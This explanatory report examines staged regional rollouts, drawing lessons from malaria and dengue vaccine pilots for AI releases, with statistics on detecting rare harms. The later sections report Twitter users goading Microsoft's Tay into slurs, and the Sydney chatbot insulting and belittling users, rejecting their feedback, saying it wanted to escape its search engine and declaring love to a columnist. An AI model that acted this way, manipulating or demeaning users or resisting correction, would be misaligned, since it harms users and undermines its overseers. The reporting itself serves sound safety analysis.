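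WHO replied that it was evaluating the introduction of an approved vaccine, which it considered good practice and not research. Parents could decline, as with any routine vaccine. Health workers told communities about the vaccine's risks and benefits and said that this was a pilot introduction. WHO also argued that drawing lots was a fair way to share limited doses, and ethics committees at WHO and in all three countries had approved the evaluation plans. The EMA had found too little evidence to list the deaths among girls even as a potential risk. The evaluation teams sought parents' consent to collect data, except in Kenya's hospitals, where they used an existing monitoring system and sought consent only for storing spinal fluid.

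The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman was unconvinced. He pointed out in an interview with Borfitz (2020), in *WHO Malaria Vaccine ‘Rollout’ In Africa Raises Ethical Questions*, that researchers often run trials of approved treatments and still ask for consent. He cared about whether the need for evidence had shaped the rollout, and he thought the random assignment suggested that it had. Several people who had helped write the guidelines that WHO's ethics committee follows also sided with the critics. Those guidelines let a committee waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. Brown (2020), in *Is “Implied Consent” Ethically Permissible in WHO’s Malaria Vaccine Pilot Introduction*, argued that the three safety signals ruled out a claim of minimal risk.

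The critics had the better argument about what parents should have been told. WHO chose at random which areas got the vaccine first, watched for particular harms and used the results to advise other countries. Parents might reasonably want to know all that, whatever WHO called the program. Kimmelman accepted that it is hard to describe an unconfirmed danger without making it sound established. A clumsy warning could have frightened families away from a vaccine that turned out to save lives, so WHO had reason to word the warning carefully. The good results don't settle the dispute, because parents had to decide before anyone knew them.

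AI companies can create the same ambiguity when they tell users that a regional launch is an ordinary product release but tell everyone else that it is a way to learn whether the product is safe.

### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Dengue is a virus spread by mosquitoes, and a second infection is more likely to be severe than the first. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, to schoolchildren aged nine and over in the regions with the most dengue. The department aimed to reach about a million children. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had dengue, and the department suspended the programme. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose and about 370,000 had received all three, according to *Estimating the proportion of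 vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

The likely explanation is that the vaccine acts like a first infection without symptoms, so when a vaccinated child who has never had dengue later catches it, the body responds as if to a second infection. The American vaccine advisers' *Dengue Vaccine* (2021) reports that in trials, about 2% of such children went to hospital with dengue within five years, compared with 1% of never-infected children who got a placebo. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap. Nobody had tested the Philippine children's blood before vaccinating them, but researchers estimate that 80 to 85% had already had dengue. On that estimate, between 125,000 and 165,000 of the vaccinated children had not.

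Closer monitoring in the Philippines would probably not have revealed the danger in time. In the trials, the risk to never-infected children was lowest in the first two years after vaccination and peaked in the third. The school programme had run for 19 months when Sanofi announced the risk. The company had evidence of it because researchers had followed trial participants, including a placebo group, for years. Introducing a product in one country first can make it seem safer than it is if other countries follow before a slow harm appears.

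Once the news was out, doctors also struggled to tell which children the vaccine had harmed. Dengvaxia protects only partially, so some vaccinated children would have fallen seriously ill anyway, but many people blamed the vaccine for every case. Researchers later developed a way to tell from blood samples whether a vaccinated child had had dengue before the first dose. *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk* reports that 10 of 23 children without an earlier infection developed symptomatic dengue after vaccination, compared with 7 of 53 who had been infected before. If the health department had stored blood from a sample of children at the start, families could have had better answers sooner.

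The damage spread beyond one vaccine. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage. After the scare, vaccination rates fell sharply, which helped measles and polio to spread. Sensational reporting and political fights contributed to the collapse, along with Sanofi's finding. A serious failure of an AI feature released in one country could likewise turn people there against safer products, including other companies'.

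The Philippine programme was also far too large to be a cautious first step. The department could have begun with a few towns and tested a sample of children for earlier infection. Even a small country may have millions of people, so an AI company that releases a feature to a whole country at once may be skipping smaller stages in which it could learn about problems while they affect fewer people.

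### Using the waiting regions as a comparison

A company that releases a product place by place can learn more if it chooses the order at random. In a stepped-wedge trial, every area begins without the product, and groups of areas then receive it one at a time, in random order, until all have it. The areas still waiting show what would have happened without it. In *The stepped wedge trial design*, Brown and Lilford (2006) recommend the design for products that will probably do more good than harm, or that nobody can deliver everywhere at once.

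Suppose an AI company wants to know whether an agent that can make payments increases fraud. It draws lots among four countries and adds one a month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | waits | has agent | has agent | has agent | has agent |
| Country B | waits | waits | has agent | has agent | has agent |
| Country C | waits | waits | waits | has agent | has agent |
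| Country D | waits | waits | waits | waits | has agent |

Suppose fraud reports in country A rise from 40 to 52 per 100,000 people in month 2. If reports in the waiting countries rise from 40 to 48 over the same month, perhaps because people shop more before Christmas, only 4 of the 12 extra reports in country A are likely to come from the agent. The company can make similar comparisons in months 3 and 4.

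In 2007 the statisticians Hussey and Hughes proposed a model that combines all the months in one estimate. In simplified form it is:

Y = μ + α + β + θX + e

Y is the fraud rate in a given country and month. The model starts from an overall average, μ, then adds α for how far that country usually differs from the average and β for whatever affects all the countries that month. X is 1 if the country has the agent and 0 if it doesn't, so θ is the agent's effect, and e is random variation. Leaving out β would make any general rise in fraud look like an effect of the agent, because more countries have the agent in later months. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) criticizes many published trials for failing to adjust for such trends.

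They also point out the model's assumptions. In its basic form, the model assumes that every country has the same monthly ups and downs, which is wrong if one of them has a big shopping festival in month 3. It also assumes that the agent has its full effect immediately and that this effect stays constant. But criminals may need months to learn how to exploit an agent, so early figures could understate the harm.

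Four countries are too few for much confidence in any case. There are only 24 possible orders, so even if the agent had no effect, the order that made it look most harmful would come up by chance one time in 24. The malaria pilots had 158 areas. Google could have run a trial on that scale in December 2026, when it opened Tasks in 184 more markets, by randomly assigning them to four batches of 46 and opening one batch a month. It would have needed fraud figures from banks or police, because its own records would not show harm in countries without the product.

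*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns against delaying something useful merely to measure its benefits when nobody seriously doubts them. It considers the stepped wedge design a good option if a rollout has to be gradual anyway. AI companies often have to release features gradually because of server capacity or legal reviews, and choosing the order at random among the countries that are ready would add little delay.

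A stepped wedge is poor at detecting slow harms, though, because no area is left for comparison once the last one gets the product. In the malaria pilots, all the vaccinating areas in each country started at about the same time, and the others waited more than three years. Researchers could therefore have detected a harm that took two years to develop. They would have missed that harm in a five-month rollout, along with the risk from Dengvaxia.

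### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A vaccine trial tests a fixed product at a known dose against a known disease. Children in Malawi were due the same four doses of RTS,S, a malaria vaccine, in 2022 as in 2019. AI products change much faster. Google's Gemini Spark became Tasks within months of its launch, and Google credited new models for the expansion in December. If Google had spent 24 months checking Spark for rare harms, as WHO did with RTS,S, most of the evidence would have been about versions that were no longer available.

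One person may ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month while another talks to it every night, but the company's logs record this difference in dose in more detail than a clinic's vaccination records would. The harder problem is that people can use the chatbot for the same amount of time but for very different purposes. One person might spend an hour debugging code, while another spends it discussing whether to stop taking their medication.

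Outcomes are harder to measure. WHO knew which three harms to look for, and a death is easy to define even when its cause is unclear, but a general-purpose agent can cause harms that nobody thought to list. Counting all deaths helped the malaria researchers because it would also have captured fatal side effects they hadn't predicted. An AI company could similarly count all reported fraud in a region without tracing each case to its agent. But broad measures detect only large effects. The malaria researchers worked for years and recorded more than a thousand deaths in each group before they could establish a 13% reduction. An agent that raised fraud by 1% could cost people a lot of money without showing up in a regional comparison.

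An AI company can still copy the malaria pilots' preparation by using its own tests to list the harms that worry it most, then choosing regions where somebody can measure them. When the product changes, the company also has to decide whether the cases of harm it has already counted are still relevant. A new button probably doesn't matter, but a new model, or letting the AI spend money without asking, could change the risks enough that the company should start counting again.

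## What can a first region reveal, and what will it miss?

Before WHO's malaria pilots began, statisticians calculated how many cases they would need to detect the harms they feared. An AI company that has heard of no serious harm in its first region needs a similar calculation, because the lack of reports could mean either that the feature is safe or that too few people have used it for the harm to appear. The company also has to consider how many cases it would hear about and whether people elsewhere will use the feature the same way.

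### How many users does it take to rule out a rare harm?

Suppose an AI agent that can make payments occasionally sends a user's savings to a stranger. Let p be the chance that this happens to any one user in the first month. Each user has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding it, and if the cases are independent, the chance that all n users avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that has seen no cases can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

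(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n users has suffered a particular harm, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

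The company needs to see no cases among 300,000 users to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000. With only 100,000 users, a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of not appearing.

n should include only people who could have suffered the harm. If 300,000 people have the agent but only 20,000 let it make a payment, n is 20,000. Time matters too, because a month without a case is weak evidence of what happens after a year of use. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many people they followed for how long.

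Thoroughness matters because companies don't hear about every case. If a company learns of only a tenth of them, it needs ten times as many users to draw the same conclusion:

| Rate to exclude | Users needed if the company learns of every case | Users needed if it learns of one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
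| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |

The last figure is larger than the population of Australia, so no small country could supply enough users.

Even a reporting rate of one in ten may be too optimistic. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that people in the UK formally reported 10% or less of bad reactions to medicines. Severe cases can go unreported too. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found that hospital staff had reported 2 of 146 reactions. Doctors have training and official forms for reporting reactions, while someone who got bad advice from a chatbot may not know that anyone wants a report.

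Reporting also varies by place. In Ghana, reports of bad drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Most of that rise probably came from people reporting a larger share of reactions, not from medicines becoming more dangerous. If an AI company begins in a country where people seldom complain, or can't complain in their own language, its feature will look safer than it is.

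Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that the databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden, alarming events are more likely to be recorded than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases' counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. The databases can show that something has gone wrong in a first region, but a lack of recorded incidents there is weak evidence that a feature is safe.

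A company's own logs are better evidence than user complaints because they record what the agent did whether or not the user complained. But they don't show what happened after the user closed the app.

The rule of three also works only for harms that would almost never happen without the feature, or whose cause is obvious. Fraud already happens without the feature. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people fall for a certain scam each year and an agent raises this to 11. The extra harm is again 1 in 100,000, but by the standard formula for comparing two groups, a company would need about 16 million people with the agent and 16 million without it for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

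### Common problems appear quickly, if somebody counts them

Some serious problems are common enough to appear in almost any region. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) applied these shares to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives over a million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

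In a first region with 300,000 weekly users, the same shares would mean about 210 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 450 with signs of suicidal planning. Even 10,000 users would include about 15 with signs of suicidal planning, so a company that looked for them would find some within a week. A chatbot with a modest number of users will therefore have to respond to people in crisis, though the estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people are unwell before they open it.

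But the company has to look for these problems. OpenAI published these estimates almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. It had long tested its models' responses on suicide and self-harm, but only then said it would add other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. Millions of people in many countries were already using ChatGPT, so more regions or users would not have helped unless OpenAI decided to measure these problems.

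Counting them is also difficult. OpenAI warns that for such rare conversations, small changes in method can alter the figures considerably. Suppose an automated detector correctly flags 90% of people who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 300,000 users, it would flag about 405 people correctly and 3,000 wrongly. If it worked slightly worse in a second country's language and wrongly flagged 1.5% there, the total for the same number of users would rise from about 3,400 to 4,900. The second country would appear to have far more people in crisis, although only the detector's accuracy differed.

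A company would therefore need people who speak the local language to check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in each region. Even experts won't always agree. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time.

A company can learn much of this before launch for problems it already knows about. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, its automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Tests like these can reveal a weakness that large before a company releases the model in any country. A first region is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

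### Why 300,000 users in one country may count as 1,000

Suppose 300,000 people in the first region have used an agent and none has suffered the harm. The rule of three then puts a limit on the risk in that region. The same limit doesn't apply to other regions, because people in one place have much in common. For instance, they may all use the same banking app. If the agent works well with that app, the 300,000 successes are little evidence that it will work well with the apps people use elsewhere.

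Statisticians measure this problem with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of users in each region, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two users from the same region are than two users from different regions. If ρ is 0, a user's region doesn't help predict their result. If ρ is 1, everyone in a region has the same result. The 1 in the formula represents each user's own variation, and (m − 1)ρ represents what the user shares with the other m − 1 users in the region. Dividing the number of users by the design effect gives the number of independent users who would provide as much information about regions in general.

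With 300,000 users in one region and a ρ of only 0.001, the design effect is 1 + 299,999 × 0.001, or about 301, so the 300,000 users count as about 1,000 independent users. Adding more people in the same region hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1,000. Spreading the same 300,000 users evenly over ten regions would lower the design effect to about 31 and raise the effective number to roughly 9,700.

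A ρ of 0.001 is small but realistic for a common outcome. If an average of 10% of users abandon a feature within a month, regional rates would typically differ from that average by about one percentage point. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, the same ρ would imply enormous differences, with nearly all the cases in a few places. That could happen if criminals wrote a successful scam in one language, but many rare harms will be more evenly spread. The figure of 1,000 therefore illustrates how little one region may reveal, and a company shouldn't treat it as exact. Nor can the company estimate ρ from a single region, because it needs at least two to see how much regions differ.

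The formula also assumes that the regions are chosen at random. Companies usually choose them for convenience, which can make the first region unrepresentative in ways that no formula corrects.

Language is the most obvious difference between regions. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with the same request in Tagalog. Culture affects what people ask for, since in some countries a worried teenager would sooner ask a chatbot than a parent. Laws affect both what people do and what gets recorded. Where banks have to refund fraud victims, victims have a reason to report it, so a company may see more reports of fraud there than in a country with more actual fraud.

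A short release can also fall in an unusual season. If a company launched a homework assistant in Australia in late December, it would learn how pupils use it during their summer holiday, but not how they use it when they have exams.

People who try an AI agent in its first week tend to like new technology, and many know that such products make mistakes. Those who join a year later may trust it more and check it less. Criminals may also ignore a feature that few people have and study it closely once it has a hundred million users. A company can't reproduce that situation in its first region, however long it waits before expanding.

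### Random users or whole regions?

A company could avoid many of these problems by releasing a feature to a random share of users everywhere. The users without it then form a control group with the same mix of countries, languages and holidays. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) gives 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% as example shares. Pausing at 50% makes sense because two equal groups give the most precise comparison.

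Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't is misleading if the feature affects both groups. For example, an agent might book restaurant tables the moment they become available. In a test on 2% of users, the agent seems to help because those users get more tables. But the number of tables hasn't changed, so the other 98% get fewer. Once everyone has the agent, the advantage disappears, and restaurants may face many speculative bookings that the small test didn't reveal.

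Statisticians call such effects interference. They also arise in software that learns from its users. If a company tests two recommendation algorithms side by side and pools their data, each benefits from the data the other generates. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines how this can lead the test to favour the worse algorithm.

Releasing a feature to a whole region reveals these effects, as Facebook's Explore Feed test did with publishers. But the company then has no control group within the region, so it has to compare the region with other places that differ from it in many ways.

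Increasing the random share in steps and comparing the effects at each step is a partial solution. If the booking agent's apparent benefit shrinks as the share rises from 2% to 50%, users are probably affecting one another. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) recommends this comparison but cautions that even a test on half of users only approximates a full release.

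An AI company could combine the two methods by giving the agent to 5% of users in one region, 50% in another and nobody in a third. Comparing people with and without the agent within each of the first two regions would show its direct effects. If people without it had more trouble getting a table in the 50% region than in the 5% region, that would suggest the agent also affects non-users. But an unrelated local event could produce the same pattern, so the company would need several regions at each level.

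### How fast should the release widen?

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm for increasing a random share of users as fast as a fixed risk budget allows. The company first chooses two numbers. B is the largest total loss it will accept, and δ (delta) is the chance it will accept of losing more than that. The algorithm has to satisfy:

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

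R is the feature's total effect on everyone who gets it during the trial. The effect on each person is their outcome with the feature minus the outcome they would have had without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so the algorithm estimates it from a control group. Losses count as negative, so B is a negative number and R has to stay above it.

The release then proceeds as follows:

1. The company divides its tolerance, δ, among the stages. For a total of 5% over ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.5%.
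2. It gives the feature to a small random group and measures the results against the control group.
3. The algorithm updates its estimate of the average effect, its uncertainty about that estimate and the amount of budget left.
4. It calculates the largest next group for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within that stage's tolerance. The group never includes more than half of the users in a stage, so that the rest can serve as a control.
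5. If no group is small enough, nobody new gets the feature.

As a rough example of step 4, suppose a company will accept at most 1,000 extra mistaken payments. After releasing its agent to 10,000 people, it estimates that the agent makes 2 extra mistaken payments per 1,000 users, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 5. At that higher rate, the agent would already have made 50 of the 1,000, leaving 950, so the next group could include 190,000 people. Better evidence that the rate was low would allow a larger group under the same limit.

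Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ten-stage releases with 500 users per stage. With a tolerance of 5%, about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget under four assumptions about how users' results varied. They also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one of the researchers worked, using simulated individuals because the real data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had widened that release at roughly the pace the algorithm recommended when it saved part of the budget for later stages.

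The algorithm failed in a fifth simulation, in which the feature did more harm at each stage than at the one before. It estimated the next stage's losses from earlier, milder results, so it released the feature to too many people. This is a serious weakness for AI products because users may come to depend on them gradually. The algorithm also assumes that one user's access doesn't affect other users, which isn't true of features like the booking agent.

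How well the budget protects users also depends on what the company measures. In the basic version, one person's gain offsets another's loss, so a company that measured average satisfaction could stay within budget while a few users lost their savings. To guard against this, the company should give each serious harm its own budget. It could then use the algorithm to increase the share of users who have the feature in the first region before releasing it in a second. The algorithm can't show whether the results will hold in the second region.

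Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study a company that keeps retraining a model and must decide in advance when to replace the version in use. The company wants improvements quickly but limits the expected number of updates that make things worse. In their model, the best wait between updates grows with the square of the ratio of noise to improvement. If the improvements stay the same size but become twice as erratic, the company should wait four times as long. Each tenfold cut in the permitted number of bad updates adds only a fixed amount to the wait.

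*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by expanding from learning by waiting. Adding users can reveal a rare fault, but some side effects appear only with time, however many users there are. The paper models a regulator controlling a company that knows more than the regulator does and may care less about harm to others. In this model, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

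Their model assumes that a company can't scale a technology back after expanding it. That assumption fits published model weights better than a hosted agent, which a company can switch off. The regulator also has to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, which is hard when nobody knows how likely the harm is.

### Comparing changes between regions

When a company releases a feature to whole regions, researchers often estimate its effect with difference-in-differences. Like a stepped-wedge trial, this method compares the change in a region that has the feature with the change in one still waiting, but it doesn't require regions to get the feature in random order. Without random order, researchers have to assume parallel trends, meaning that both regions would have changed by the same amount if neither had got the feature. Suppose complaints about debt collectors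 rise from 20 to 26 per 100,000 people in the first region, where an AI company has released a budgeting assistant, and from 10 to 13 in a region still waiting. Researchers would subtract the second increase from the first and attribute 3 extra complaints per 100,000 people to the assistant. But complaints rose by 30% in both regions, so if a weaker economy raises complaints by the same percentage everywhere, the assistant had no effect.

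Researchers can't tell from the two regions' figures which interpretation is right. They can check whether the figures moved together in earlier years, and they can choose a comparison region that began at a similar level, so that the answer depends less on the assumption.

Having only a few regions makes the problem worse. A bank failure or a local election might push up complaints in the first region in the same month as the launch, and measuring ten million more people there would only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined. To see how unusual the change was, researchers can calculate the assistant's "effect" in each waiting region as if it had launched there too. With nine waiting regions, the launch region would show the largest increase one time in ten by chance alone. Researchers would need at least 19 waiting regions to bring that down to one in 20, the usual standard.

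### Facebook and student mental health

Facebook began as a staged rollout. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so each college got access on a particular date, and most of its students soon joined. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used those dates to estimate how Facebook had affected students.

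The researchers matched Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They combined answers about symptoms such as hopelessness, exhaustion and suicidal thoughts into an index of poor mental health, then compared changes in the index at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that hadn't.

After Facebook arrived, the index rose by 0.085 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores normally vary. That is about 22% of the effect other research has found for losing a job. The researchers calculated that it was equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew the longer students had access, at least over the first few semesters. The phased-release algorithm failed when effects grew over time in this way.

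The survey had no questions about Facebook use, so the estimate covers every student at a college, including those who never joined. That was an advantage here, because someone who stays off Facebook can still feel excluded when friends organise parties there. A test that gave access to a random share of students would also have mixed people with and without access in the same social circles.

But Facebook didn't choose the colleges at random. It began with elite universities and reached many less selective ones later, partly because it had few servers and wanted to seem exclusive. Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, argues in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that this weakens the result. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's organisers told the researchers only which semester each college got Facebook, which left four groups to compare. Students in the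 earliest group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. That makes it risky to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

When the researchers left out the earliest group, their estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, so chance alone could explain the remaining estimate. The drop is well within the margin of error, so it weakens the evidence without contradicting it. The researchers replied to Eckles that leaving out the earliest group might hide a real effect, because those students had used Facebook longest and many were at higher risk. They had also compared students at the same college, in the same semester, who had had access for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with a community college. The study supports the view that early Facebook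 harmed some students, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

The staged rollout made a slow harm measurable, since a launch at every college on the same day would have left no students without Facebook to compare with those who had it. But the results came too late to influence the rollout. The study appeared 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard and 14 years after students answered the last survey questions. For 675 of the colleges, the researchers had to reconstruct launch dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. Facebook could easily have published a list of dates, and anyone with the survey data could then have begun the analysis while students were still joining.

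Even a prompt analysis could have measured only short-term effects. Nearly every American college had Facebook by the end of 2005, so the researchers could compare colleges with and without it for only about two semesters after the one in which it arrived. AI companies often leave less time between a feature's first release and its wider one, and OpenAI left only a week with its group chats.

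## Did early regional tests of chatbots give useful warning?

Microsoft has twice offered a chatbot to the public in Asia before releasing a similar one in the United States. Its Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, showed no sign of the problems its American counterpart would cause. A complaint from its test in India closely described the problems that would follow, but Microsoft launched anyway. In 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who liked it, but withdrew the update days after releasing it to everyone.

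### XiaoIce and Tay

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a social chatbot, which people talk to mainly for company. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), Microsoft researchers report that users felt emotionally supported and had a more positive outlook after talking to it. By early 2016 Microsoft was saying that some 40 million people used XiaoIce. Fortune (2016) gave a smaller figure of 15 million users among XiaoIce's 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. Even 15 million is far more people than a pilot needs to reveal common faults.

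On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an English-speaking chatbot, on Twitter. Peter Lee, who helped run Microsoft's research division, said XiaoIce's success had made the company curious whether a similar chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". Twitter users soon goaded Tay into posting racial slurs and calling feminism a "cancer", as Matsakis (2023) recalls in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours.

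Lee apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters into Tay and tested it with varied groups of users, but had overlooked the kind of attack a group of people then organised.

XiaoIce's record was weak evidence about the risk of users deliberately corrupting a chatbot. The rule of three should count only users who tried hard to do this, and Fortune suggested that China had few of them because the authorities censored the web heavily and would probably have shut down trolls. If only 3,000 of XiaoIce's millions of users had made a serious attempt, a record with no failures would still have been consistent with one attempt in 1,000 succeeding, and one success on Twitter is enough to make headlines.

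But censorship is only a plausible explanation. In a comparison of the two chatbots, Santa Clara University's ethics centre quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who also suspected that their different surroundings explained the results but called this an intuition. Tay and XiaoIce differed in language, audience and platform, so nobody can tell from one success and one failure which difference mattered most. Microsoft had changed so much at once that it should have treated Tay as a new product.

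Microsoft's main measurement wouldn't have given useful warning either. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018), the company optimised XiaoIce for long-term engagement, measured by the average number of turns in a conversation, which was 23. Somebody who spends an hour trying to make a chatbot praise Hitler also produces a lot of turns, so an attack could have looked like a success.

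A small American pilot might have missed the problem too, since trolls have little reason to attack a chatbot that hardly anyone can see. Microsoft would have had a better chance of finding it by paying people to attack Tay before launch, which is known as red teaming. The company at least noticed quickly because Tay failed in public, and could switch it off because it ran on Microsoft's own servers.

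### Sydney in India

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and opened a preview to selected users. Some of them soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or argued with them. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published one in which it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape from the search engine and told him that it loved him.

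On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India started a thread on Microsoft's support forum to complain about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the user said that Sydney had become rude when compared with a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply: "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Other people in the thread described similar experiences, and one wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the thread on 20 February 2023.

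Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine. But Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reported that the thread's history showed no edits to the original post or the replies. A hoaxer in November would have had to guess the style of replies that became famous three months later, so the complaint is very probably real.

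Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the company had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020. She said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", and that what Microsoft had learned had helped inform the new Bing. The Verge also reported public tests from 2021 in a small number of countries, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). Schmidt thought Indonesia was one of them, but Microsoft mentioned only India in its statements.

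It is unclear from Roulston's reply how closely the chatbot in the complaint resembled the one Microsoft launched. If Microsoft had replaced the model since November, the new one might not have had the same fault. The company still had a reason to check, and it would have taken an afternoon to repeat the user's conversation with the new model before launch.

Accounts later differed over which model Microsoft had used in India. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests had included GPT-4, then unreleased. According to the *NZ Herald*'s version of the article, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Days later Shaw partly retracted this, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4. That makes the Indian tests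 more relevant to the launch than "earlier models" suggests, though it doesn't show which model the forum user was talking to.

### Who read the complaint?

Matsakis reports that a Microsoft customer service worker replied to an online complaint about the Sydney chatbot by saying she wasn't sure she understood and asking, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" She evidently hadn't heard of Sydney, and nothing in the public record shows that she passed the complaint on.

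Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, appears not to have seen the thread. On 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post, he wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his staff seemed to have missed some complaints. He was probably sincere, because an executive who knew about the thread would have been foolish to make a claim that anyone could disprove with a web search.

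Some reporters inferred that Microsoft knew more. Digital Trends thought it significant that the user had asked to give feedback and report the chatbot, but a complaint made to a chatbot may never reach an employee. Bloomberg began a story in The Star by saying that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses. In the statement quoted there, Microsoft said only that it had learned from its tests and was continuing to tune its techniques. It didn't mention aggression or say when it had first heard of the problem.

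Kokotajlo's account suggests that a warning did reach people with authority by another route. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, using processes that Microsoft says the two companies set up in 2021. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began its Indian tests without the board's approval, that the board learned of them from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. Shaw at first disputed this too, but then corrected himself and confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though he said it had approved them later. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and the article doesn't say whether the forum thread was among the reports.

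OpenAI also warned Microsoft directly about the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Microsoft might have launched on the same day even if Parakhin's team had read every post on the forum, because it was racing Google and went ahead despite a warning from the company that made the model.

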